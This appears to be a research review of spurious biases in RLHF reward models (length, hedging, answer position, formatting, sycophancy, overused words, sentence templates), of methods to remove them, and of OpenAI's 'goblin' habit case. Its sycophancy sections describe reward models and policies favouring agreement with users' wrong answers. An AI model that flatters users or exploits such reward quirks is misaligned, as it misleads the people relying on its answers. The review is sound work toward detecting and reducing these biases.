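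In earlier layers, a signal's contribution to the score can be an even poorer guide to its effect, because later layers may compensate for a change. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared contributions with effects in two reward models. Each component of the network adds something to the final vector, so each has an exact share of the score. Nadaf calculated these shares for about 695 preference pairs per model, then swapped each component's output between the better and the worse answer, let the rest of the network run, and recorded the change in score. Components with larger shares did not tend to have larger effects; the average rank correlation between the two was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other.

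### Length, hedging and answer position

*One Bias After Another* applies the projection to the final vectors of five reward models. Four are recent, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and most of these rank near the top of their benchmark. The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa.

They studied length with math word problems, because a solution can be made longer and stay correct. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution (171 words on average) and a wrong one (184 words), then expanded the correct one to 477 words. The probe is the difference between the long and short correct solutions. The table shows how often the correct solution scored higher than the wrong one.

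| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long correct solution, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias toward longer solutions. It can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they are about equally long, and it picks the correct one only when that one is longer. Removing the direction returned its accuracy to roughly chance, since the removal doesn't make the model able to judge mathematics. The four recent models favour shorter solutions, and their accuracy dropped by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solution was long. Removing the direction recovered about three quarters of that loss in three of them, but only about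 a quarter in Skywork-Llama-8B.

The researchers call this an overcorrection and attribute it to training data that developers curated to prevent length bias. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model with and without the curation. The penalty may also be specific to padded solutions. On the varied answers in RewardBench 2, the scores of all four recent models still rise with length (correlations of 0.27 to 0.47), perhaps because longer answers there are often better.

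The test of hedging comes closest to a test of sentence form. One version of each answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and the other began "The answer is". When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong answer was direct, accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average, and by 9 to 31 points depending on the model. After removal, the average effect for each model was between a loss of 1.8 points and a gain of 3.6.

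Removing the general penalty for hedging also made a useful signal much clearer. On one dataset, Skywork-Llama-8B had favoured the direct version of a correct answer on 99 per cent of the questions it ranked correctly and 87 per cent of those it ranked incorrectly. After removal, these figures were 74 and 23 per cent, so the model now mostly favoured hedging on questions it ranked incorrectly.

Results were weaker for answer position. The researchers moved the correct option among positions A to D in multiple-choice questions and measured how much accuracy varied. On mathematics questions, removing a set of position directions reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa, but only from 7.8 to 6.4 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, and it had no effect on Skywork-Llama-8B.

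To check for side effects, they ran RewardBench 2 again. Average accuracy fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent when they removed length, position and hedging together. Their statistical test rules out a loss of more than 5 points, a generous margin, since 5 points also separate the top five models on that benchmark. They also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems. Removing length raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, but the gain came from DeBERTa, and the other four models barely changed.

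### Sycophancy and model style

*One Bias After Another* classifies length, hedging and position as simple biases, for which this kind of removal works, and sycophancy and model style as complex biases, for which it does not.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers included a suggested answer in the user's message. On questions that a reward model got right without a suggestion, it favoured a wrong suggested answer 24 to 63 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then removed the direction that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on a set of reasoning tasks, harmful agreement fell from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent, but the share of errors that a correct suggestion fixed also fell, from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. For the AllenAI model on mathematics, harmful agreement rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent.

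The contrast set makes this trade-off likely because it contrasts agreement with disagreement, rather than unwarranted with warranted agreement. In a separate test, the researchers trained linear classifiers to distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a correct one. The AUC was 0.49 to 0.77, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for distinguishing long solutions from short ones. The lower AUC is unsurprising, since the classifier has to detect whether the suggestion is correct.

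To measure model style, the researchers calculated how typical each of 4,800 answers was of a particular language model m:

style score = log-probability per byte under m − median of the same quantity under nine other models

They then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude across ten language models, but the largest was 0.37, which corresponds to 14 per cent of the variance in ranks. The researchers conclude that familiar styles contaminate the rewards. However, all five reward models had their highest correlation with the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a negative correlation with that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Text typical of the larger model may be better, so the correlations could reflect quality instead.

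The evidence that style is complex is also weak. The researchers removed the direction that a classifier used to recognise style, then trained a second classifier. Its AUC was 0.53 to 0.62, compared with 0.66 to 0.85 before the removal, so one direction held most of the information a linear classifier could use. The results for position were similar, yet the researchers class position as simple. They also class length as simple, although its AUC in the smallest Skywork model fell only from 1.00 to 0.77. They report no test of how removing a style direction changes the rewards.

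For semantic features, it probably matters more whether someone can recognise the unwanted feature without judging the answer. In the example of annotators who rejected answers about sustainable fashion, "mentions sustainability" may well correspond to one direction, and removing it would end a general penalty for the subject. But "brings in sustainability where it is irrelevant" depends on the prompt, just as unwarranted agreement depends on the truth. Removing the direction would also stop the model from rewarding sustainability in an answer about cutting a factory's emissions. Similarly, a reward for a syntactic template should be easier to remove if the model gives it everywhere than if it depends on the topic. These experiments tested neither case.

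### Neurons that track format

Researchers can also intervene on individual neurons. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* measured five features in 500 RewardBench examples: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and the share of words that also occur in the prompt. For each feature, the researchers picked the neurons whose activation had the highest and lowest correlations with it. Their method, CIRM, holds these neurons at their median values while the reward model scores new answers.

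CIRM edited 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GRM (2 billion parameters) and 0.085 per cent in FsfairX (7 billion). In both models, the neurons most correlated with the features were mainly in the early layers. The exception was word overlap in FsfairX, which the researchers link to the summaries in its training data, since summaries naturally repeat words from the prompt.

CIRM's effects on scoring were small. When the better answer was shorter, CIRM raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9 to 78.0 per cent, while a simple length penalty raised it to 85.1 per cent. The penalty lowered accuracy when the better answer was longer, but CIRM did not. When the better answer had fewer paragraphs, CIRM lowered the accuracy of both models.

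Policies often did better when trained on preferences that the edited models had labelled. With FsfairX, a Llama policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.8 to 39.5 per cent. Reduced bias probably doesn't explain this gain, because the edit barely changed how often FsfairX chose the longer answer (63.2 per cent before, 63.4 after), and the other features changed little too. The edit did reduce some of GRM's biases. The researchers used the same 500 examples to find the neurons and to decide how many to edit, which they acknowledge risks overfitting.

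### Sparse features for format and content

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which sparse autoencoders are designed to separate. Movva and colleagues trained theirs on the differences between answers in a dataset, but researchers can also train one on a model's own vectors. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used existing autoencoders of this second kind to find and suppress formatting signals in six reward models based on Llama.

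GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown, each with a plain-text version that kept the same words. For each sparse feature, the researchers calculated how much more active it was in the Markdown version. They rescaled the mean and variance of this difference, then divided the mean by the variance, which favours features that respond strongly and consistently. They set the ten highest-ranked features to zero, converted the result back into ordinary vectors and ran the rest of the reward model to get a score.

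They tested the method on RM-Bench, which has three kinds of answer pair. The correct answer is formatted better than the incorrect one in Easy pairs, the same in Normal pairs and worse in Hard pairs.

| Average accuracy of six models | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| After suppressing ten features | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |

A model that ignored formatting would do equally well on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 42 to 30 points, so the ten features accounted for a little under a third of it. The small drop on Normal pairs suggests that the models lost little of their ability to judge content.

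Sun and colleagues conclude that sparse features are necessary, because accuracy fell to near chance when they instead subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain-text vectors. But they subtracted the same vector from every answer, whether or not it was formatted. In one Skywork model, this raised accuracy on Hard pairs to 81.5 per cent and lowered it on Easy pairs to 20.8 per cent, so it seems to have reversed the preference for formatting. They didn't compare their method with a projection, which would remove only as much of the formatting direction as each answer's vector contains.

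Most of the strongest format features were in layers 1 to 3. The search covered only the first ten layers, because the autoencoders came from the base model and reproduced the reward models' later vectors poorly. CIRM examined all layers and also found format mainly in the early ones, which makes the result more credible.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, looked for content instead. They built a new kind of reward model, called SARM, which cuts off the language model halfway up and calculates the reward directly from sparse features:

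r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

In this formula, z is how active a feature is and w is its weight. The autoencoder was trained only on the last token of each sentence, to capture the meaning of whole sentences instead of single words. GPT-4o then named each feature based on texts that activated it. The features named "calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations" had positive weights, while "derogatory and offensive" and "harmful actions and advice" had negative ones.

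The reward for calculations may spread to a whole topic. The weight applies to every answer with the calculations feature, so it could raise the scores of mathematics answers in general, though the researchers don't report how many points the feature adds.

In a test of control over SARM, multiplying the weight of one safety feature raised scores for good answers to safety prompts and left scores for other answers about the same. The feature is therefore selective, but this test doesn't show how much the original model depended on it. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, and 68.4 when a random layer of the same size replaced the trained autoencoder.

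The feature names are only approximate. One text that activated the "ethical considerations" feature was a stock closing sentence that offered to answer further questions and had no ethical content. In *SteerRM*, an automatic label described one feature as marking sections about "key features or attributes of items or concepts", but the examples show that it responds to the asterisks that produce bold type. A developer who trusted the label might mistake a format bias for a preference about content.

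### Editing the output layer

If the output layer is linear, subtracting a direction from u has the same effect on scores as subtracting it from h. A developer can therefore edit the output layer once and use the reward model as usual.

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) removed several directions at once from eight reward models. They had GPT-5-mini add one flaw, such as a false appeal to authority or a missing caveat, to good answers on law and policy while keeping the length about the same. For each model, they chose the three or four types of flaw it handled worst and averaged the difference in h over the pairs it got wrong. Removing these directions raised accuracy on new pairs with the same flaws by 21 points. On pairs from another source, in which polished writing hides errors, average accuracy fell from 79.8 to 78.7 per cent. The directions may be specific to those flaws, or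 to the way GPT-5-mini writes them.

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked which direction to remove for a given feature. They trained a sparse autoencoder with one coordinate for each of seven features, including length, hedging and sycophancy. They used word counts, similar measurements and controlled rewrites to train each coordinate to track its feature. The coordinates correlated with their features at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.26 for the best matches in an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

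Removing the direction that the autoencoder uses to represent a feature raised accuracy by only about half a point on each of three benchmarks. Removing the direction in which h varies with the feature raised it by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. The gains probably differ because features occur together in real answers, so a reward model can still detect hedging from the features that usually accompany it after the hedging direction is removed. Combining several edits, chosen separately for each dataset, increased the gains to 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points.

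In two of the three benchmarks, the worse answer in each pair has the more appealing style. The unedited models were right only 33 per cent of the time on one of these two. A model could improve on both by either ignoring the appealing style or penalising it, so we can't tell from these gains whether the edited models are neutral or overcorrected.

The researchers also trained policies with the original and edited versions of one reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies trained with the edited version to be less sycophantic than the others and about as good or better overall. This seems to contradict the finding that sycophancy resists removal, but the researchers didn't report whether these policies also agreed less often with users who were right, which was the drawback in *One Bias After Another*.

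### What else a contrast set picks up

A probe captures any consistent difference between the two halves of its contrast set, intended or not. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on reasoning texts that had earned high or low rewards. Some of its features separated the two groups well and looked like signals of good reasoning. But 99 per cent of the high-reward texts put their final answer in a box, compared with 69 per cent of the low-reward texts. Length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed answer alone separated the groups with an AUC of 0.70, so the features largely tracked whether a solution was complete.

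The hedging probe carries a similar risk, because all its hedged answers began with the same words. To check how far it generalises, the researchers examined 257 comparisons from RewardBench 2 in which removing the direction changed the winner. GPT-5.1 rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how much uncertainty it expressed. The new winners averaged 3.29 and the old ones 2.40, so the probe seems to capture more than that shared opening, though the difference is modest.

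A contrast set for a syntactic template would need pairs of answers with the same meaning, where only one answer in each pair uses the template. The wording would have to vary across pairs, as in a training experiment on templates, so that the probe doesn't just detect a stock phrase.

### Removing useful information

A direction can carry both a bias and useful information. *One Bias After Another* also added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers, then checked whether a reward model favoured higher confidence on the questions it ranked correctly. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half of each direction (α = 0.5) still raised the correlation to 0.33 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and left it unchanged for Skywork-Llama-8B.

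The accuracy lost by suppressing features can also depend on the reward model. Sun and colleagues suppressed format features found in a Skywork model in Tulu-3-8B, which has the same base architecture. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 33.9 to 62.3 per cent, but accuracy on Normal pairs, where formatting is equal, fell from 73.8 to 63.4 per cent. Suppressing features chosen for Tulu itself raised Hard accuracy only to 44.2 per cent but lowered Normal accuracy by just 0.2 points. If only Hard pairs had been tested, the transferred features would have looked like the better choice, even though suppressing them made the model worse at judging content.

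## Evidence from deployed models: OpenAI's creature metaphors and overused words

Companies rarely publish anything about the reward signals behind their commercial chatbots, so most research uses public reward models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) is a partial exception. It traces ChatGPT's then-recent habit of mentioning goblins to a single reward signal.

### How the goblins came to light

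In November 2025, soon after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

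Creature words became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy", whose instructions described a playful mentor and called for "playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT:

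(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

These counts show where the habit was concentrated but not what caused it. The instructions alone might have led the model to use more creature metaphors, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games.

### Comparing outputs for the same task

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs the model had generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited.

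This comparison isolates the reward's effect much better than counting words in traffic. Both groups of outputs respond to the same task, so neither the users' choice of subject nor a prompt offset can explain the difference in score. Looking at each reward signal separately also shows which signal favours the words.

However, the outputs were not matched pairs. An output that calls a software bug a "little goblin" is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI could have tested whether the word itself raised the score by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in otherwise identical outputs and rescoring them, but it reports no such test. The policy could have learned to use the word either way, because reinforcement learning makes everything in a high-scoring output more likely, including words that did not affect the score.

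OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were or how many datasets it audited. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2 per cent is 21, with higher scores for creature words in 16 of them. If creature words had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 38. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but OpenAI singled out this signal after looking at several, which makes chance somewhat more plausible.

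OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the Nerdy reward, which is the biggest gap in its account. It may have trained a reward model on preference pairs in which the chosen answers contained more creature metaphors. Or it may have used a language model to grade how nerdy each output was, in which case the bias could have come from the grader, without any preference data. The case is good evidence that an unintended reward for a kind of metaphor can affect a commercial product, but it doesn't establish that a spurious correlation in preference data was the source.

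### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only to outputs generated with the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of goblin mentions appeared in other ChatGPT responses. To see whether the behaviour was spreading, the company tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

Two rates can rise by the same factor even when their absolute levels are very different. Suppose mentions of goblins rose from 40 to 80 per 1,000 responses with the prompt and from 0.5 to 1 without it. Both rates doubled, but the increase was 40 mentions per 1,000 responses with the prompt and only 0.5 without it. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If training raises the score for "goblin" by the same amount in every context, the probability of this rare word is multiplied by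 about the same factor everywhere, which could produce this pattern.

OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from the Nerdy training. Another factor that affected both conditions could also have caused the parallel rise, and ruling that out would require a training run without the Nerdy reward.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in small open models. They fine-tuned the models, each with a different system prompt, on answers that always included the word "goblin", and then tested them with other prompts. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", a Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56.0 per cent of its answers with that prompt and 39.4 per cent with others. After training with a "Playful Mentor" prompt, which sounds much like Nerdy, the gap between that prompt and others was 61.9 points, so the habit was largely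 confined to the training prompt.

This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, because Zhao and colleagues measured the gap in percentage points. By that measure, OpenAI's models also mentioned goblins mostly under the Nerdy prompt. Earlier training greatly reduced the gap, though. The average fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points when the researchers first taught a model to mention goblins without a system prompt and then trained it again with a more specific prompt.

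Reusing a model's outputs could have a similar effect. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful outputs, some of which mention goblins, and the company then fine-tunes the next model on such outputs. That model learns to mention goblins by imitation, even if nothing rewards them any more.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had it

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered out training data that contained creature words. The filtering took some judgement, because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

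These measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. Retiring the personality therefore reduced the mentions in GPT-5.4, where they still depended on the prompt, but couldn't remove them from GPT-5.5, which had learned to produce them more generally.

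As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, banned talk of creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Such an instruction suppresses the words without changing what the model has learned. It became public when OpenAI posted Codex material on GitHub, and Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the prompt included it twice.

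Zhao and colleagues tried to limit the spread during training by penalising the Qwen model for changing its answers when it had no system prompt. Mentions with other prompts fell from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent, while mentions with the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0 per cent. The penalty largely confined the habit to the training prompt but didn't correct the reward that produced it.

### Overused words and human raters

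Researchers outside AI companies can't inspect the rewards, so they look for words that chatbots overuse and test whether people prefer text containing them. Juzek and Ward of Florida State University did this with 201 participants from India in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), then ran a larger study.

That second study, Juzek and Ward's *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), compared how two versions of a small Llama model continued 9,853 medical abstracts. Meta had trained the Instruct version on human preferences, but not the Base version. Instruct used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for Base, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. Of 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, all but one were also more common in its continuations than in the human-written endings. Meta had also trained Instruct to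 follow instructions, so preference training is not the only difference between the two versions.

The researchers therefore made 30 pairs of abstracts of about equal length, with many of these words in one abstract and few in the other. They recruited participants from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters. In 4,039 ratings, people chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4 per cent of the time. A reward model that learned only this preference would score that abstract higher by ln(52.4 / 47.6), or about 0.10 points.

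Even this small preference is less certain than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and pairs, but it tests whether the share differs from zero rather than from 50 per cent, which would mean no preference. Its standard error of about 1.6 points gives a 95 per cent interval of 49.3 to 55.5 per cent, which includes 50 per cent.

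"Nuanced", the word whose use increased most, also fits the explanation badly. When the abstract with more overused words included "nuanced", people chose that abstract only 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent for the other pairs. Readers may have come to recognise the word as typical of chatbots. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it needs a separate test.

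### "Rather than" and "not X, but Y"

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studied the construction "X rather than Y". It occurred 0.13 times per 1,000 words in language-processing papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in papers from 2026. When two recent GPT models wrote papers from real titles and abstracts, their first drafts used it 1.6 to 2.2 times per 1,000 words.

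The researchers looked for a cause by checking whether such constructions predict the chosen answer in four preference datasets. The table gives odds ratios at equal length, so a value above 1 means that answers with the construction were more likely to be chosen than answers of the same length without it.

| Dataset | Who judged | "rather than" | "not only X but Y" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
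| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 1.24 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | GPT-4o | 1.09 | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.14 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 1.24 | 1.13 | 1.35 |

An odds ratio of 1.37 means that if only one of two equally long answers contains "rather than", people choose that answer about 58 per cent of the time. The association is clear, but answers that draw such contrasts may also be more precise.

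The researchers also tested four Skywork reward models on 424 sentences from papers. They compared each original, which contained "rather than Y", with a version in which Claude had replaced that phrase with a clause of the same length that drew no contrast. The models scored the original higher in 67 to 71 per cent of cases. The original clauses may have fitted the papers better than Claude's replacements, so this difference can't be attributed to the sentence form alone.

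In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of sentence form. They studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models used 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as human writers did. They rewrote each sentence as "Y, not X", which keeps both claims but reverses their order, and then selected pairs that a language model had rated equal on every quality except the clarity of the construction. Three of five reward models scored the original higher in 73 to 78 per cent of these pairs, excluding ties. A fourth showed this preference only weakly, and the fifth generally favoured the reversed order. These results are some of the most direct evidence that a reward model can favour a sentence form when the content stays the same.

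The same three reward models favoured the original order even where the contrast was unnecessary. One commentary said Lionel Messi's World Cup title was "not because he finally won" but because of two decades of effort, although nobody had suggested otherwise. A language model used as a judge still preferred this sentence, even though its output described the logic as slightly odd. Peng and colleagues classified 52.8 per cent of 307 uses by commercial models as correct but unnecessary, compared with a third of 33 human uses.

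Evidence that preference training creates these habits is weaker. Peng and colleagues found that, in two preference datasets, chosen answers contained the Mandarin construction more often than rejected ones, and that its frequency rose after DPO in both model families they could check. But ten of the twelve open models they tested used it less than people do. Zamaraeva and colleagues found no sign that preference training made "rather than" more common in Tulu 3, although they counted only a few instances. In papers written from 2026 abstracts, the phrase appeared 0.44 times per 1,000 words after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.22 times after DPO. The habit is strongest in commercial models, whose preference data outsiders can't examine.

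*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) reports that Claude models used emphatic corrections, such as "This is not a course. It is a journey", about twice as often as human writers in speeches but only a fifth as often in informal answers to questions. A general reward for the form would also have trouble explaining this result, since it should make the form common in those answers too. Boggia attributes the pattern to human feedback but acknowledges that this is an inference. The differences are also uncertain, because neither would remain significant after correcting for tests across seven genres.

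### Habits that nobody reports

Chatbots' habits can change before outsiders work out what caused them. An August 2026 study quoted by Gruber (2026) found that ChatGPT now uses markedly fewer em-dashes than human writers, although many people still see them as a sign of AI text. When a habit disappears, outsiders usually can't tell whether the company changed the reward, filtered the data or added an instruction.

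The known cases are also a biased sample. A goblin in an answer about software is easy to notice, and anyone can search for the word. Few users would notice that a chatbot had begun to favour a sequence of adjectives and nouns, and even fewer might notice a habit confined to one subject. The number of published cases is therefore a poor guide to how common such biases are.

A company could look for sentence patterns that its reward model favours without waiting for complaints. It already has many outputs for the same task, along with their rewards. It could repeat OpenAI's comparison for every common syntactic template, then test the suspicious ones with matched pairs.

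## Removing the correlation as a test of the diagnosis

If a reward model learned to favour a sentence template from a correlation in the preference data, then breaking the correlation and retraining should make the model rely on the template less, without making it a worse judge of quality. Retraining can therefore test the diagnosis as well as reduce the bias. However, retraining on pairs that penalise a feature, as in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, could hide a bias from any source, so pairs that neither reward nor penalise the feature are more informative.

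### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues add ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in features that shouldn't matter, such as the same answer with and without a template. The researchers pick one of the two at random and label it chosen. The training objective stays the same.

Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss for a tie with a score difference of m is:

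tie loss = −½ · [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

This is lowest when m is zero, so ties train the model to give both answers the same score. If the score is a weighted sum of features, *Selective Tie Learning* shows that one training step on a tie changes each weight by:

change in weight = −η · ½ · tanh(m/2) · d

Here η is the learning rate, and d is how much more of the feature the first answer has. The factor tanh(m/2) is zero when the scores are equal and approaches 1 or −1 as the gap grows. Both answers are equally good, so d is zero for quality and the step does not change the quality weight. If the first answer has the template and scores higher, the template's weight falls. The labels must be random, because always choosing the plain version would train a penalty on the template instead.

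In the toy case from the theory section, the template outweighed the estimate of quality. Adding tied pairs whose responses differ only in the template changes the exact solution as follows.

| Ties per ordinary pair | Weight on quality | Weight on the template | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy once the template is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 80% | 50% |
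| 1 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 70% | 70% |

With one tie per pair, the estimate of quality already decides every comparison. Accuracy on data like the training data falls by 10 points, but only because the template was a useful clue there. A developer who saw this drop might wrongly conclude that the repair had made the model worse at estimating quality.

Moya and colleagues tested ties on their hotel task, in which irrelevant details were correlated with a hotel's utility in training. They built the ties from hotels of nearly equal utility whose irrelevant details differed as much as possible. With ties, the small Llama model's accuracy stayed at 92 per cent on new pairs with the same correlation. It rose from 74.0 to 82.9 per cent when the details were uncorrelated with utility, and from 64.2 to 86.7 per cent when the correlation was reversed. If the three tests are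 equally hard, the model probably still relies on the details to some extent, because ignoring them would give equal accuracy on all three.

The researchers planted this correlation, so they knew what had caused the reliance. For an ordinary reward model, reducing the reliance by training on ties would not show what caused it, because a tie shrinks a score gap whether the gap came from the preference data or from the base model. To find out which was responsible, a developer could rebalance the original pairs so that the template wins half the time, retrain without ties, and check whether the reliance disappears.

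A pair of equal overall quality is not always a good tie, because the two responses may differ in qualities worth rewarding. If one translation is more fluent and the other more accurate, a judge may call them equal, but a random label on that pair would shrink the weights on both fluency and accuracy. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made performance worse in translation and summarisation, but adding the same pairs to versions of DPO that treat a tie as a possible outcome did not. The shrinking of useful weights may explain this result.

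In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) use preferences instead of random labels. If a reward model favours a long answer A over a shorter answer B, they rewrite the answers to change their length but not their meaning. If most rewrites reverse the ranking, they conclude that length drove the preference and train the model to favour B over a version of A that is as short as B. They also train it to favour A over an equally long answer with worse content, which should preserve its ability to distinguish good content from bad. A reversal isn't evidence of bias if the shorter version has lost something useful, so they use a classifier to check that the meaning is the same.

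### Which ties help most

Some ties help much more than others. If a model already gives both answers the same score, training on the tie changes nothing. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore trains a model on the ordinary pairs first, scores a pool of candidate ties with it, and keeps those with the largest score gaps.

A large gap makes the training step stronger, and it also suggests that the two answers differ in the features the model relies on most. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected reduction in reliance is proportional to:

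m · tanh(m/2)

By this formula, a tie with a gap of 2 points helps about 76 times as much as one with a gap of 0.2. The result holds when the amount of tie training is small, scores are weighted sums of features, and the unwanted features in the ties are normally distributed and vary in the same proportions as in the ordinary data.

A tie can also increase reliance on a feature. Suppose a model gives 2 points for one template and 1 point for another, and a tie pairs an answer using the first with an answer using the second. The first answer scores higher, so the training step lowers the first template's weight and raises the second's. The paper's more compute-intensive selection method estimates how much each tie would raise or lower overall reliance. In linear simulations, these estimates had the right sign for 99.8 per cent of ties, but the simple rule worked almost as well.

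The researchers then trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on two tasks and tested it with the correlations reversed. One task was a version of the hotel comparison. In the other, the chosen answer was always the safe one and usually contained more copies of an emoji than the rejected answer. To make a tie, they paired the chosen answer with a copy that had another hotel's irrelevant details or no emojis.

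| Task | Accuracy with 500 random ties | Accuracy with the 500 largest-gap ties |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. On emojis, it took 500 selected ties to beat 750 random ones.

Selecting by score gap could make the reward model worse outside such controlled tasks. If a rewrite accidentally makes an answer worse, a good reward model will give the two versions very different scores, and the rule will pick that pair first. Training on it would teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality. Removing emojis is very unlikely to cause this problem, but asking a language model to rephrase a sentence can, so someone should check the ties with the largest gaps by hand.

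### Answers borrowed from other prompts

A developer can build such ties only for features that somebody has thought of. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, avoid this requirement by attaching answers to prompts they weren't written for. For each prompt, they take its own two answers and four answers from two other prompts. These six answers form 15 pairs, which they label as follows:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original label stays.
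- If only one belongs to the prompt, that answer wins.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie.

The first rule covers one pair, the second covers eight and the third covers six. If chosen answers use bold type more often, bold type predicts the label in the original pair. In the other 14 pairs, originally chosen and originally rejected answers appear equally often on the winning side, so bold type does not predict the label on average. The same is true of any feature unrelated to the prompt, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

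The best evidence comes from an experiment with a planted phrase. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10 per cent of the chosen answers. They trained one reward model on this data and another on the same data plus the borrowed answers. They then inserted the phrase at random into a policy's outputs and had each model pick the best of 8 or 64. The model trained with borrowed answers picked outputs with the phrase less often. This supports the diagnosis because the researchers had planted the correlation themselves, and weakening it reduced the model's reliance on the phrase.

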